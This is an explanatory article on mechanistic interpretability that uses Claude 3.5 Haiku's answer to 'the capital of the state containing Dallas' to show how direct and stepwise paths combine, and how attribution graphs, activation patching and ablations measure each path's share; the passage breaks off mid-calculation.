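# Shortcut and stepwise paths behind a single language model answer

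## What does it mean for one answer to come from two paths?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next piece of text a score. It computes these scores through billions of arithmetic operations that nobody designed by hand. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those operations do, and they have repeatedly found that a single answer can come from more than one path.

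The usual example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. When it is given the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it adds "Austin". The model could infer that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it could have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin that doesn't involve Texas, perhaps because its training text had sentences much like this one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation behind this answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found that the model used both paths at once.

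A two-hop question has an answer of the form g(f(x)). In "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", x is Dallas, f is "the state containing" and g is "the capital of". The intermediate result f(x), Texas, is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. A stepwise path through the model computes the bridge entity and then uses it to get the answer. A direct path gets from x to the answer without passing through the bridge entity. The literature also calls stepwise paths "compositional" or "multi-hop", and direct paths "shortcut" or "idiomatic". The g(f(x)) notation also applies outside geography. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use it for the birth year of a book's author, the Spanish for a word's antonym, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

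Much smaller networks trained on a single task often turn out to contain a single clean algorithm. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that finds paths through tree diagrams. It works backwards from the goal, one level of the tree per layer, with a one-step lookahead rule to help when the chain is too long. For addition on a clock face, researchers proposed two rival algorithms, "Clock" and "Pizza", for different small networks. Work on such networks raised the question of whether a large model, which learns from many kinds of text at once, also ends up with one algorithm per task. For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues answered that it has a "bag of heuristics" instead. Each heuristic is a rule that uses some property of the input to favour a range of answers, and is right only for some inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark then found the Clock algorithm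 in large models. Lindsey and colleagues report that several mechanisms running in parallel are "the rule, not the exception" across the prompts they studied, though they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A running sum that every layer can read

These models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. It can, for instance, bring information about "Dallas" to the final word "is", where the model has to produce its next token. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on one position at a time and computes new information from what is already there,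 such as information about Texas from information about Dallas.

Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The growing total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, but that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A single attention head (one of several independent units in an attention layer) typically works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions, so two heads can easily write to the stream without affecting each other's output.

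In the Dallas question, that persistence means information about Dallas is still in the stream when information about Texas appears. A later layer can use either or both.

At the top of the stack, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is that token's logit, the raw score that a last step converts into a probability. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes this out, and in words it comes to:

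logit of "Austin" = contribution of the starting vector + contributions of all attention layers + contributions of all MLPs

(This leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector.) So if one component promotes "Austin" because of Texas and another promotes it because of Dallas, their contributions add without any coordination between the components.

Whole layers are too coarse to explain why a component favours Austin. Single neurons are not much better, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore break the model's activity into features, which are directions or units that respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or capital cities. Features add to the same running sum, so the same arithmetic applies to them.

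It may still seem odd that a one-step route and a two-step route can exist side by side in a stack where everything goes through the same layers in the same order. A small calculation shows how. Take just two blocks, A and B, and pretend that both are linear, meaning that their response to a sum is the sum of their responses. The input is x. After the first block the stream holds x + Ax. The second block reads all of that and adds B(x + Ax), so the stream ends up as:

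x + Ax + Bx + BAx

Each of the four terms is a route through the network. In the third, B could turn Dallas straight into Austin. In the fourth, A could turn Dallas into Texas, and B could then turn Texas into Austin. Both routes run in a single pass, and their outputs are added to the same total. Each further block doubles the number of terms, so ten blocks give 1,024. Elhage and colleagues call this method path expansion and use it to rewrite small attention-only transformers as sums of end-to-end paths.

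They also use "direct path" for the first term, x alone, in which a token goes from input to output without passing through any layer. This is much narrower than a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Without attention, no information moves between positions, so the final "is" is the only token in the Dallas prompt that can affect the answer this way. The narrow path is useful for pairs of adjacent words, such as "Barack" and "Obama". A route from Dallas to Austin has to go through at least one attention layer and may go through many layers, but it is direct if it skips Texas.

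*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-layer model that was given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which contains an invented name, and completed the acronym with "DAG". In the paper's diagram of the computation, features for the word "Digital" promote features for writing a D in the right place, which promote features for "DAG" as a whole, which raise the logit, the model's score for "DAG". Each of these groups of features also has a direct edge to the logit, so "Digital" affects the score both directly and through the intermediate features.

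The two-block calculation treats the blocks as linear, but MLPs are not linear, and neither is the step that computes attention weights. A real block B that receives Dallas and Texas together may respond quite differently from the sum of its responses to each. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that any later component can in principle read what any earlier one wrote, but the nonlinear part of the computation stays inside the components and does not split into paths. The architecture therefore guarantees that several paths are available, but how much each one contributes to a given logit is undefined until someone chooses how to handle the nonlinear parts.

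All of this happens before the model produces the first token of its answer. If the model first writes "Dallas is in Texas", the bridge entity becomes part of the input to the next pass, which appears to make the task much easier. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports that even when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was instructed to work through the bridge entity internally, without writing it down, it successfully combined two facts only 6.1% of the time.

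### Redundant paths, complementary paths, and different paths for different questions

"The model uses two mechanisms" can describe three quite different situations.

In the Dallas case the paths are redundant. The path through Texas and the path that skips it both favour the whole answer, "Austin", so either might be enough alone. Only an experiment can settle whether it is, because a path can favour the right answer too weakly to produce it without help. Philosophers call it overdetermination when an effect has several causes and each is sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that this causes problems for interpretability. The standard causal test is to change one component and see whether the output changes. If a second component would have produced the same output anyway, the output stays the same and the test fails to detect a real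 cause.

Complementary paths each supply only part of the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the sum, another determines its last digit, and Claude needs both to get 95.

Factual recall has complementary paths too, even with a single hop. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in an open model called Pythia-2.8b. Some attention heads take their information from the subject and favour things to do with the Colosseum, whatever the question was. (On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a head of this kind still pushes "basketball".) Other heads take theirs from the words "country of" and favour a whole range of countries, with little regard to the subject. With some invented numbers, the sum works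 like this:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Italy ties with Rome on the subject's contribution and with Spain on the relation's, so it scores highest only when the two are added. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif and found that most of the mechanisms could not do the task alone.

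The line between redundant and complementary paths is not sharp. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway leads from Jordan to "basketball" and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. The second clearly supplies only part of the answer. The first might be enough on its own, depending on how far it raises "basketball" above alternatives such as "NBA" or "Chicago".

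The third situation doesn't have to involve two paths on any one question. Khandelwal and Pavlick checked whether the intermediate result appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 (3B), a small open model from Meta. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the intermediate result appeared on nearly every example. For "bogus", "authentic" appeared before "auténtico". When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director appeared on almost no examples. So the same model can be stepwise on one kind of question and, as far as this method can detect, direct on another.

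These are easy to confuse because they can produce the same average. Suppose that the bridge entity has, on average, half the influence on the answer that it would have in a purely stepwise model. Each path might contribute half the support for every answer, or the model might answer half the questions entirely stepwise and the rest entirely directly. Disabling the stepwise path would make every answer less reliable in the first case, but in the second it would make half the answers fail and leave the rest unchanged.

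Detecting a path inside a model does not show how much it affects the answer. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), which looks for signs of the bridge entity inside models, notes that a two-hop pathway may be present without largely determining the output.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

"Shortcut" can mean the direct path inside the model, or it can describe the model's behaviour. In the behavioural sense, people say that a model took a shortcut if it answers a two-hop question correctly but gets one of the hops wrong when asked each separately, because it seems not to have reached the answer by combining the two facts.

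A model's ability to answer each hop separately doesn't show which path it takes on the full question. A direct path can be active even in a model that answers both hops correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick restricted their analysis to examples where the model got every hop right, and the film directors were still missing from the middle layers. A model can also fail a hop in isolation and still run a stepwise path on the full question. The wording of the separate question might lead it to a valid answer other than the expected one, such as "the United States" for "Where is Dallas?" Or its stepwise path might have a faulty first step and still reach the right answer by luck, as when the model mistakes a book's author for another writer born in the same year.

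Models often answer each hop correctly and then fail the combined question, so passing both hops does not show that the stepwise path works, either. This failure is called the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick found it in Llama 3 (3B) on 20% to 100% of the examples where the model got every hop right, depending on the task. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which the model retrieved the correct bridge entity internally, but its higher layers often did not use it.

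Researchers do mix the two meanings. Under one heading, Pan and colleagues discuss both a part of the model, the "shortcut neurons" that link the first entity of a question to the last, and a test result, a drop in performance by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove the questions that invite shortcuts. They interpret the drop as a sign that much of the apparent reasoning is illusory. But performance would also drop if the model had a weak stepwise path and a helpful direct path on the same question. Better evidence for their interpretation comes from inside the model, where a tool that translates internal activity into words found no sign of the bridge entity on the shortcut-prone questions.

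## How can the contribution of each path be measured?

Dividing a logit between two paths is hard because MLPs and attention are nonlinear. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing or freezing the nonlinear parts. Patching keeps them intact and reruns the model with one thing changed. Decoding methods such as the logit lens only read what a layer contains, which is easier but gives weaker evidence of each path's contribution.

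To see what each method measures, suppose that on the Dallas prompt the direct path adds 2 to the logit for "Austin" and the stepwise path, through Texas, adds 3, for a total of 5. "Sacramento", the capital of California, has a logit of 0, and every other token's logit is low enough to ignore. The model converts logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so "Austin" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁰), or 99.3%. Each path's weight is its share of the "Austin" logit, which is 40% for the direct path and 60% for the stepwise one. In a real model, researchers can observe the total logit directly, but they have to work out how much each path contributed.

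### Adding up an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which they train to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few active features. Each feature takes input from the residual stream at one layer. If that input exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds to the reconstructed MLP output of its own layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

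The transcoder's outputs don't exactly match those of the real MLPs, so for each prompt the method computes the difference and adds it back as a fixed quantity. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. The method also freezes the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each of the others) at the values they had when the real model ran on that prompt, and does the same for the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, so each feature's input and each logit are exactly the sum of the edges arriving from tokens, error nodes and earlier features.

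The value of an edge is:

edge = activation of the source × (virtual weight + attention-carried weight)

The virtual weight measures how closely the direction the source writes aligns with the direction the target responds to, and it is the same on every prompt. The attention-carried weight covers what attention heads move from source to target, often between positions. It changes from prompt to prompt because it depends on where the heads attend.

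In the example, suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.75 to the Texas feature. The edge between them is 4 × 0.75 = 3, and if the Texas feature has no other input, its activation is also 3. Both features are at the word "Dallas", so only attention can carry their effects to the final "is". If the attention-carried weight to the "Austin" logit is 0.5 from the Dallas feature and 1 from the Texas feature, their edges to that logit are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 3 × 1 = 3.

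Real graphs have far more than two paths. To add them up, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight, then rescale the weights of the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled weights. Here the direct path has a strength of 0.4, and the stepwise path has 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. If a quarter of the Texas feature's input came from the word "state", the stepwise path from Dallas would have a strength of only 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. With the rescaled weights in a matrix A, the one-edge paths are in A, the two-edge paths are in A², and so on. The total influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of A + A² + A³ + …. The series ends because information in the graph only flows forwards.

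These shares can change even when neither path does. Suppose another feature lowers the "Austin" logit by 1. The logit falls to 4, but the absolute values of the edges into it now add up to 6. The direct path's share therefore drops from 40% to 33%, and the stepwise path's from 60% to 50%.

Error nodes cause a different problem. They have no incoming edges, so the trace stops there. If an error node supplied an extra 1 on top of the original 2 and 3, the direct path's true share could be anywhere from a third to a half, depending on where that 1 came from. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative of their 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the words of the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes.

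Frozen attention can hide a step altogether. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph has edges running directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Attention heads selected that "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this step. A graph of the Dallas prompt could likewise give the direct path too much weight if information about Texas affected the answer by changing the attention patterns.

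*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool for making these graphs. It defines an edge's weight as the direct effect of one node on another, and a node's weight as the change in the output, through every path that leaves the node, if its activation were set to zero. In the example, the Dallas feature's edge to the "Austin" logit has a weight of 2, but setting the feature to zero would lower the logit by the full 5, because the Texas feature would turn off too.

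These calculations are exact for the replacement model, but not necessarily for the real one. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the real model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs implied. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to make a graph a useful source of hypotheses. But the replacement's response to a disturbance drifts away from the real model's over successive layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can show several of the model's steps as one. The interventions also kept attention frozen, so they could not reveal any effects hidden by freezing it.

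### Swapping the city and swapping the state

Activation patching works on the model itself. A researcher runs the model on a second prompt, such as one that asks about Oakland, California, instead of Dallas, and saves its activations. They then rerun the Dallas prompt but replace the activation that represents Texas with the saved one that represents California. In the example, "Austin" loses the 3 that came through Texas and "Sacramento" gains 3. The direct path still gives "Austin" 2, so "Sacramento" becomes the most likely answer, with a probability of 73%.

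This experiment is based on causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause acts through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), an early application to language models, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and measured how much of a model's gender bias flowed through each.

The definitions are from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, and date back to 2001. Let x be Dallas and x′ be Oakland, and let M(x) be the bridge that the model computes for x. Y(x, M(x′)) is then the "Austin" logit when the model reads "Dallas" but has California as its bridge. The three effects are:

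total effect (TE) = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

natural direct effect (NDE) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

If the "Austin" logit is 0 on the Oakland prompt, the total effect is 5, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 3. They add up because the example is linear. In general there is a remainder:

TE = NDE + NIE + INT

INT = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′, M(x′))

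Substituting the definitions confirms this, since everything cancels except the total effect. INT, the interaction, measures how much more or less the bridge matters when the rest of the model is also processing Dallas.

Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing if the patient takes it without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin also does nothing by itself, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The patient still recovers when taking both, so the whole effect is interaction.

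The same can happen between the paths to "Austin". Let the direct path still deliver 2 and the stepwise path 3, but let them pass through a later layer that does one of three things:

| What the later layer does | Logit with both paths | Direct path only | Stepwise path only | NDE | NIE | INT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds them | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Adds them, but passes on at most 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
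| Passes on only what exceeds 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With the cap, either path alone is enough to bring the "Austin" logit to its maximum of 2. Replacing Texas with California in the Dallas run therefore leaves the logit at 2, and a researcher might conclude that the bridge contributes nothing. Inserting Texas into the Oakland run raises the logit from 0 to 2, and the researcher might instead conclude that the bridge accounts for the whole answer. With the threshold of 3, the results are reversed. Removing Texas eliminates the answer, and inserting it has no effect.

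Researchers call the first procedure noising, because it puts a foreign activation into the original run, and the second denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two measure different quantities. Denoising gives the NIE as defined above, and noising gives the NIE plus the interaction. The paper follows a different naming convention, in which "natural indirect effect" means the noising result and Pearl's quantity is the "pure indirect effect". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) uses the same convention. Two studies can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same path simply because they define the term differently.

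The difference is often large in practice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures on several tasks. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. In another task, the model has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the second prompt had no repeated name, the correlation on this task fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019.

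In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the right name to the output scored 2.575 by denoising but only 0.294 by noising, so it behaves rather like a path under the cap. The heads that detect the repeated name, by contrast, scored close to zero by denoising, because the second prompt contained no repetition to detect, but ranked among the most important heads in the model by noising.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of how far swapping the prompts moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. Similar prompts therefore limit the interaction and give cleaner measurements. But they can also hide a mechanism by leaving it unchanged. For example, the heads that detect repeated names nearly drop out of the rankings when the second prompt also contains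 a repeated name.

Replacing an attention head's output affects every path that leaves it. Path patching restricts the change to the route between a chosen sender and receiver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the name-completion task, first runs the model on both prompts and saves every head's output. It then reruns the original prompt with the sender's output replaced and all other heads frozen, and records what reaches the receiver. Finally, it runs the original prompt again, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measures how the answer changes.

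If the receiver is the end of the residual stream, this measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. As *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains, researchers usually start with the heads that have the largest direct effects, then find the heads that influence those, and keep working backwards.

*Interpretability in the Wild* counts a head's effect through later MLPs as "direct", because its procedure freezes the other attention heads but recomputes the MLPs. If a head carries Dallas to the final position and an MLP there turns it into Texas and then Austin, that counts as the head's direct effect, even though it is a stepwise path. To separate the shortcut from the stepwise path, a researcher would have to freeze that MLP as well, or at least the part of its output that represents Texas.

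Path patching can also test the claim that a set of paths doesn't matter, by feeding unrelated text to all of them at once. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) did this in a two-layer model for the paths through two heads that continue repeated sequences. The model's prediction loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token, so those paths clearly mattered.

### A bridge that is readable may not be in use

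The logit lens requires no intervention. It compares the residual stream at a middle layer with the model's stored vocabulary vectors, as if that layer were the last. If "Texas" ranks near the top at that layer on the Dallas prompt, the model has probably computed the bridge.

Patchscopes, a 2024 method, inserts a middle-layer vector at one position in a separate prompt, which leads the model to repeat or describe whatever is there. It can decode content that doesn't correspond to a single token, such as "a city in Texas". But the model keeps computing as it processes the separate prompt, so it might derive Texas there from a vector that contained only Dallas.

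Even a perfect decoder couldn't show how much each path contributes. In the running example, the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1 to the "Austin" logit. In a second, hypothetical model, the feature is just as active but its weight to "Austin" is 0, and the direct path supplies the whole logit of 5. The decoder would detect Texas equally clearly in both models, although the stepwise path supplies 60% of the logit in the first and none in the second. Failing to detect Texas wouldn't rule out the stepwise path either, because the model might store the bridge in a form that later layers can use but that doesn't match the vocabulary vectors.

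*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) shows how to test whether a model uses a bridge that can be read from its activity. Its prompts are lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," which Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, should continue with "Ottawa". The bridge is the country, which the prompt never mentions. In one pair of attention heads, activity was similar for prompts that shared a country, whatever the type of question. This shows that the heads represent the country but not that the model uses it.

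The study next patched these heads, using prompts chosen to avoid a confound. Suppose someone patches activity from an Oakland prompt into the Dallas prompt and the model answers "Sacramento". The patched activity might have represented California, or it might already have represented Sacramento, in which case the result is not evidence of a stepwise path. So the study patched activity from prompts whose answer is the calling code of a university's country into prompts whose answer is the capital of a city's country. If the heads had carried the finished answer, the model's output should have shifted towards a calling code.

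After the patch, the model's answer moved towards the other country's capital. That capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch, but afterwards it was in the top ten at least 73% of the time and in first place more than 40% of the time. Researchers call the share of such swaps that produce the expected answer interchange intervention accuracy. This is strong evidence for a stepwise path in Gemma-2-27B. It doesn't measure the weight of any direct path, because a direct path could be active on the same prompts but be outweighed by the effect of the new country.

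### When removing a path changes too little

In the capped example, one path's contribution is hidden because another path was already sufficient. Removing a path can also change what the rest of the model does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model. They measured each layer's importance first by applying the logit lens to its output, to see how much it added directly to the top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the answer's logit fell.

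For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although the drop should be at least as large because later layers also lose the removed layer's output. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its own contribution, and late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

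If that figure applied to the Texas path, removing the path would directly lower the "Austin" logit by 3, but later layers would restore 2.1, leaving a net drop of only 0.9. An ablation would then put the path's weight at 18% instead of 60%. Both numbers are correct, but 60% is the path's contribution in the unmodified run, while 18% is the net effect of removing it.

Later work found that self-repair is widespread but partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in individual attention heads of the open model Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of the model's training data. Many heads showed it, including some in the last layer. Only the final normalisation step comes after those heads, with no attention layers or MLPs that could compensate for them, so some of what looks like a backup mechanism may just be rescaling.

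Later tests also complicated the best-known case. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified eight "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that became important when the researchers disabled the heads that normally copy the name, and four of the eight behaved much like the originals. Vaidvanathan and colleagues retested them with other patches. Three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, so they seem to contribute in parallel all along. Another backup head did compensate when the main heads were disabled, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31, and one that normally hurts performance began to help.

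Researchers need to measure the second path both before and after removing the first, as McGrath and colleagues did, to tell whether it was active all along or started up only after the removal. Removing both paths together also helps. In the capped example, removing either path alone has no effect, but removing both causes a drop of 2. A real model has too many combinations of components to test them all, though, and the results can be strange. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small did less harm to the name-completion task than replacing those of the 26 heads that supposedly perform it. The other heads help when those 26 are intact but push towards the wrong name when the 26 are replaced.

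What a researcher puts in place of the removed activation matters just as much. With the simple additive version of the example, these are the results of several ways to intervene:

| Intervention | "Austin" logit | "Sacramento" logit | Probability of "Austin" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Remove the direct path | 3 | 0 | 95.3% |
| Set Texas to zero | 2 | 0 | 88.1% |
| Replace Texas with California | 2 | 3 | 26.9% |
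| Multiply Texas by −1 | −1 | 0 | 26.9% |

Setting Texas to zero (zero ablation) removes 60% of the "Austin" logit, but "Austin" remains the answer by a wide margin. Replacing Texas with California lowers the "Austin" logit by exactly the same amount and also raises the logit of a rival answer, which changes the model's answer. Judged only by the model's final answers, the stepwise path would seem dispensable in the first test and decisive in the second.

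Neither choice is always better. For a feature that is inactive on most text, zero is a normal value. For the whole output of an attention head, zero or an average over many prompts may be a value that later layers have never received. An activation from another prompt is a value the model does produce, but the result then depends on which prompt is used. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each measurement because the effects varied so much between them. Ameisen and colleagues multiply features by −1 or a more negative number because setting them to zero often has too little effect. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

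The choice of score can also change the weight a path is given. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* measures how far a patch reduces the gap between the original answer and the alternative, as a fraction of the original gap. The gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento" starts at 5, and replacing Texas with California takes it to −1, a drop of 6, or 120% of the original gap. This is a reasonable measure of how strongly a patch redirects the answer, but because it can exceed 100%, it can't be read as a path's share of the answer.

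A different second prompt can also make the path weights disappear. Suppose the researcher swaps Dallas for Houston instead of Oakland. Houston is also in Texas, so the bridge stays the same, and if the model links Houston to Austin as strongly as it links Dallas to Austin, the direct path still contributes 2. The total effect is then zero, and neither path has any share of it. Because both cities lead to the same answer, comparing them can't explain why the model prefers "Austin" to "Sacramento".

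A path's weight therefore always depends on the baseline and the method used to measure it. "The stepwise path contributes 60%" is incomplete because it specifies neither. A complete version would be "Compared with the Oakland prompt, inserting Texas accounts for 60% of the rise in the 'Austin' logit." Another study with a different baseline or method could find 18% for the same path in the same model and be equally correct.

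## What do circuit studies find in two-hop factual questions?

Lindsey and colleagues do not report how much each path contributes to the answer for the real Dallas prompt. Their graph shows Claude 3.5 Haiku getting from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and directly, and their experiments show that changing the Texas step changes the answer. This is good evidence for a working stepwise path and some evidence for a direct one.

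### Six groups of features

A full attribution graph has too many features to follow one at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped the important ones by hand according to the role they play on this prompt. They fixed the groups and labels before running any experiments on them.

Three groups of features correspond to the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" in the prompt. Some of the "capital" features respond most to the English word, while others respond to the idea in several languages, including in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. A fourth group represents Texas, and its features respond to various Texan subjects, such as the state's law and government, but not to any one city. The last two groups affect what the model writes next. "Say a capital" features make the names of capitals more likely, and "say Austin" features make "Austin" more likely. One of the "say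 Austin" features responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it in this group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most.

In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, with some help from "state". Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together raise the "Austin" logit, partly through edges straight to the logit and partly by activating "say Austin". This is the stepwise path. The graph also has a direct path, an edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that skips Texas.

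The parts of the stepwise path complement each other. The "Texas" part alone would favour "Houston" as well as "Austin", and the "say a capital" part alone would favour "Sacramento" as much as "Austin". The direct path probably depends on the word "capital" too, since the model has learned much about Dallas that is unrelated to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues compare this wiring to a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern from the biologist Uri Alon's catalogue of circuits in living cells. In such a loop, one element activates a second, and both activate a third. The loop is coherent if the direct and indirect routes push the third element in the same direction. Here, Dallas activates Texas, and both activate "say Austin". The comparison fits the wiring, but it doesn't show whether the paths are redundant, because the third element needs both inputs in some gene circuits with this wiring,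 while either input is enough in others.

The graph also has a late feature that lowers the model's score for "Austin" in places where "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence. Negative contributions like this one make it harder to measure a path's share of the answer.

### Inhibiting one group at a time

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real one. They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −2 and recorded the probabilities of the next token:

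| Group multiplied by −2 | Likely next tokens | Probability of "Austin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "Austin" (98%) | 98% |
| Dallas | "Albany" (34%), "Sacramento" (33%) | 3% or less |
| Texas | "located" (8%), "not" (7%) | 6% |
| Say a capital | "Texas" (76%), "located" (4%) | 1% |
| Capital | "Texas" (66%), "the" (6%) | 2% or less |
| State | "Austin" (91%), "the" (1%) | 91% |

Most of these results fit the labels. Inhibiting "say a capital" leaves Texas available to the model but stops it favouring capitals, so it writes "Texas". When Dallas is inhibited, the model still favours capitals, but those of other states. The word "state" matters very little.

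The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct edges by construction. Because these effects are a weaker test, Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

None of these experiments separates the two paths. Both start at the Dallas features, and inhibiting those features reduces the Texas and "say Austin" features to 0% of their normal activity. The loss of "Austin" could therefore come from cutting either path or both.

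Inhibiting Texas is more informative, because the Dallas features stay at full strength and can still act through the direct path. The "say Austin" features keep 21% of their activity. Some of that activity comes from "say a capital", which also feeds the "say Austin" features, and this is one reason the 21% can't be taken as the direct path's share.

The other problem is that multiplying by −2 subtracts the Texas features' contribution three times, once to bring it to zero and twice more to make it negative. If the response were linear, a drop of 79 percentage points would mean that the contribution was only about 26 points, and switching the Texas features off would leave the "say Austin" features at about 74%. The features have thresholds, so 74% isn't reliable either. But the gap between that estimate and the 21% that remained after the intervention shows how badly a strong intervention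 can mislead anyone who reads a path's share directly from the result.

### Replacing Texas with California, or Byzantium

The swap is a better test of whether the stepwise path works. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the Dallas graph has Texas ones. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −2 and activated the California features at double strength. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They did the same with features from four other prompts:

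| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland | California | 2× | "Sacramento" (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | "Atlanta" (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | "Victoria" (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | "Beijing" (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | "Constantinople" (93%) |

The last row is especially hard to explain as memorisation. The prompt still asks about the state containing Dallas, and the model's training text is very unlikely to have contained a sentence linking that question to Constantinople. The natural explanation is that the later part of the model supplies the capital of whatever place is represented in the middle. Places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the features for those places may fit less naturally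 into this circuit.

So the stepwise path can decide the answer. But the swap doesn't show how much that path contributes when nobody intervenes. Suppose, as in the simple additive example, that the direct path adds *d* to the "Austin" logit and the stepwise path adds *s*. Suppose also that California features promote "Sacramento" as strongly as Texas features promote "Austin". After the swap, the logits are:

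"Austin" = *d* − 2*s*

"Sacramento" = 2*s*

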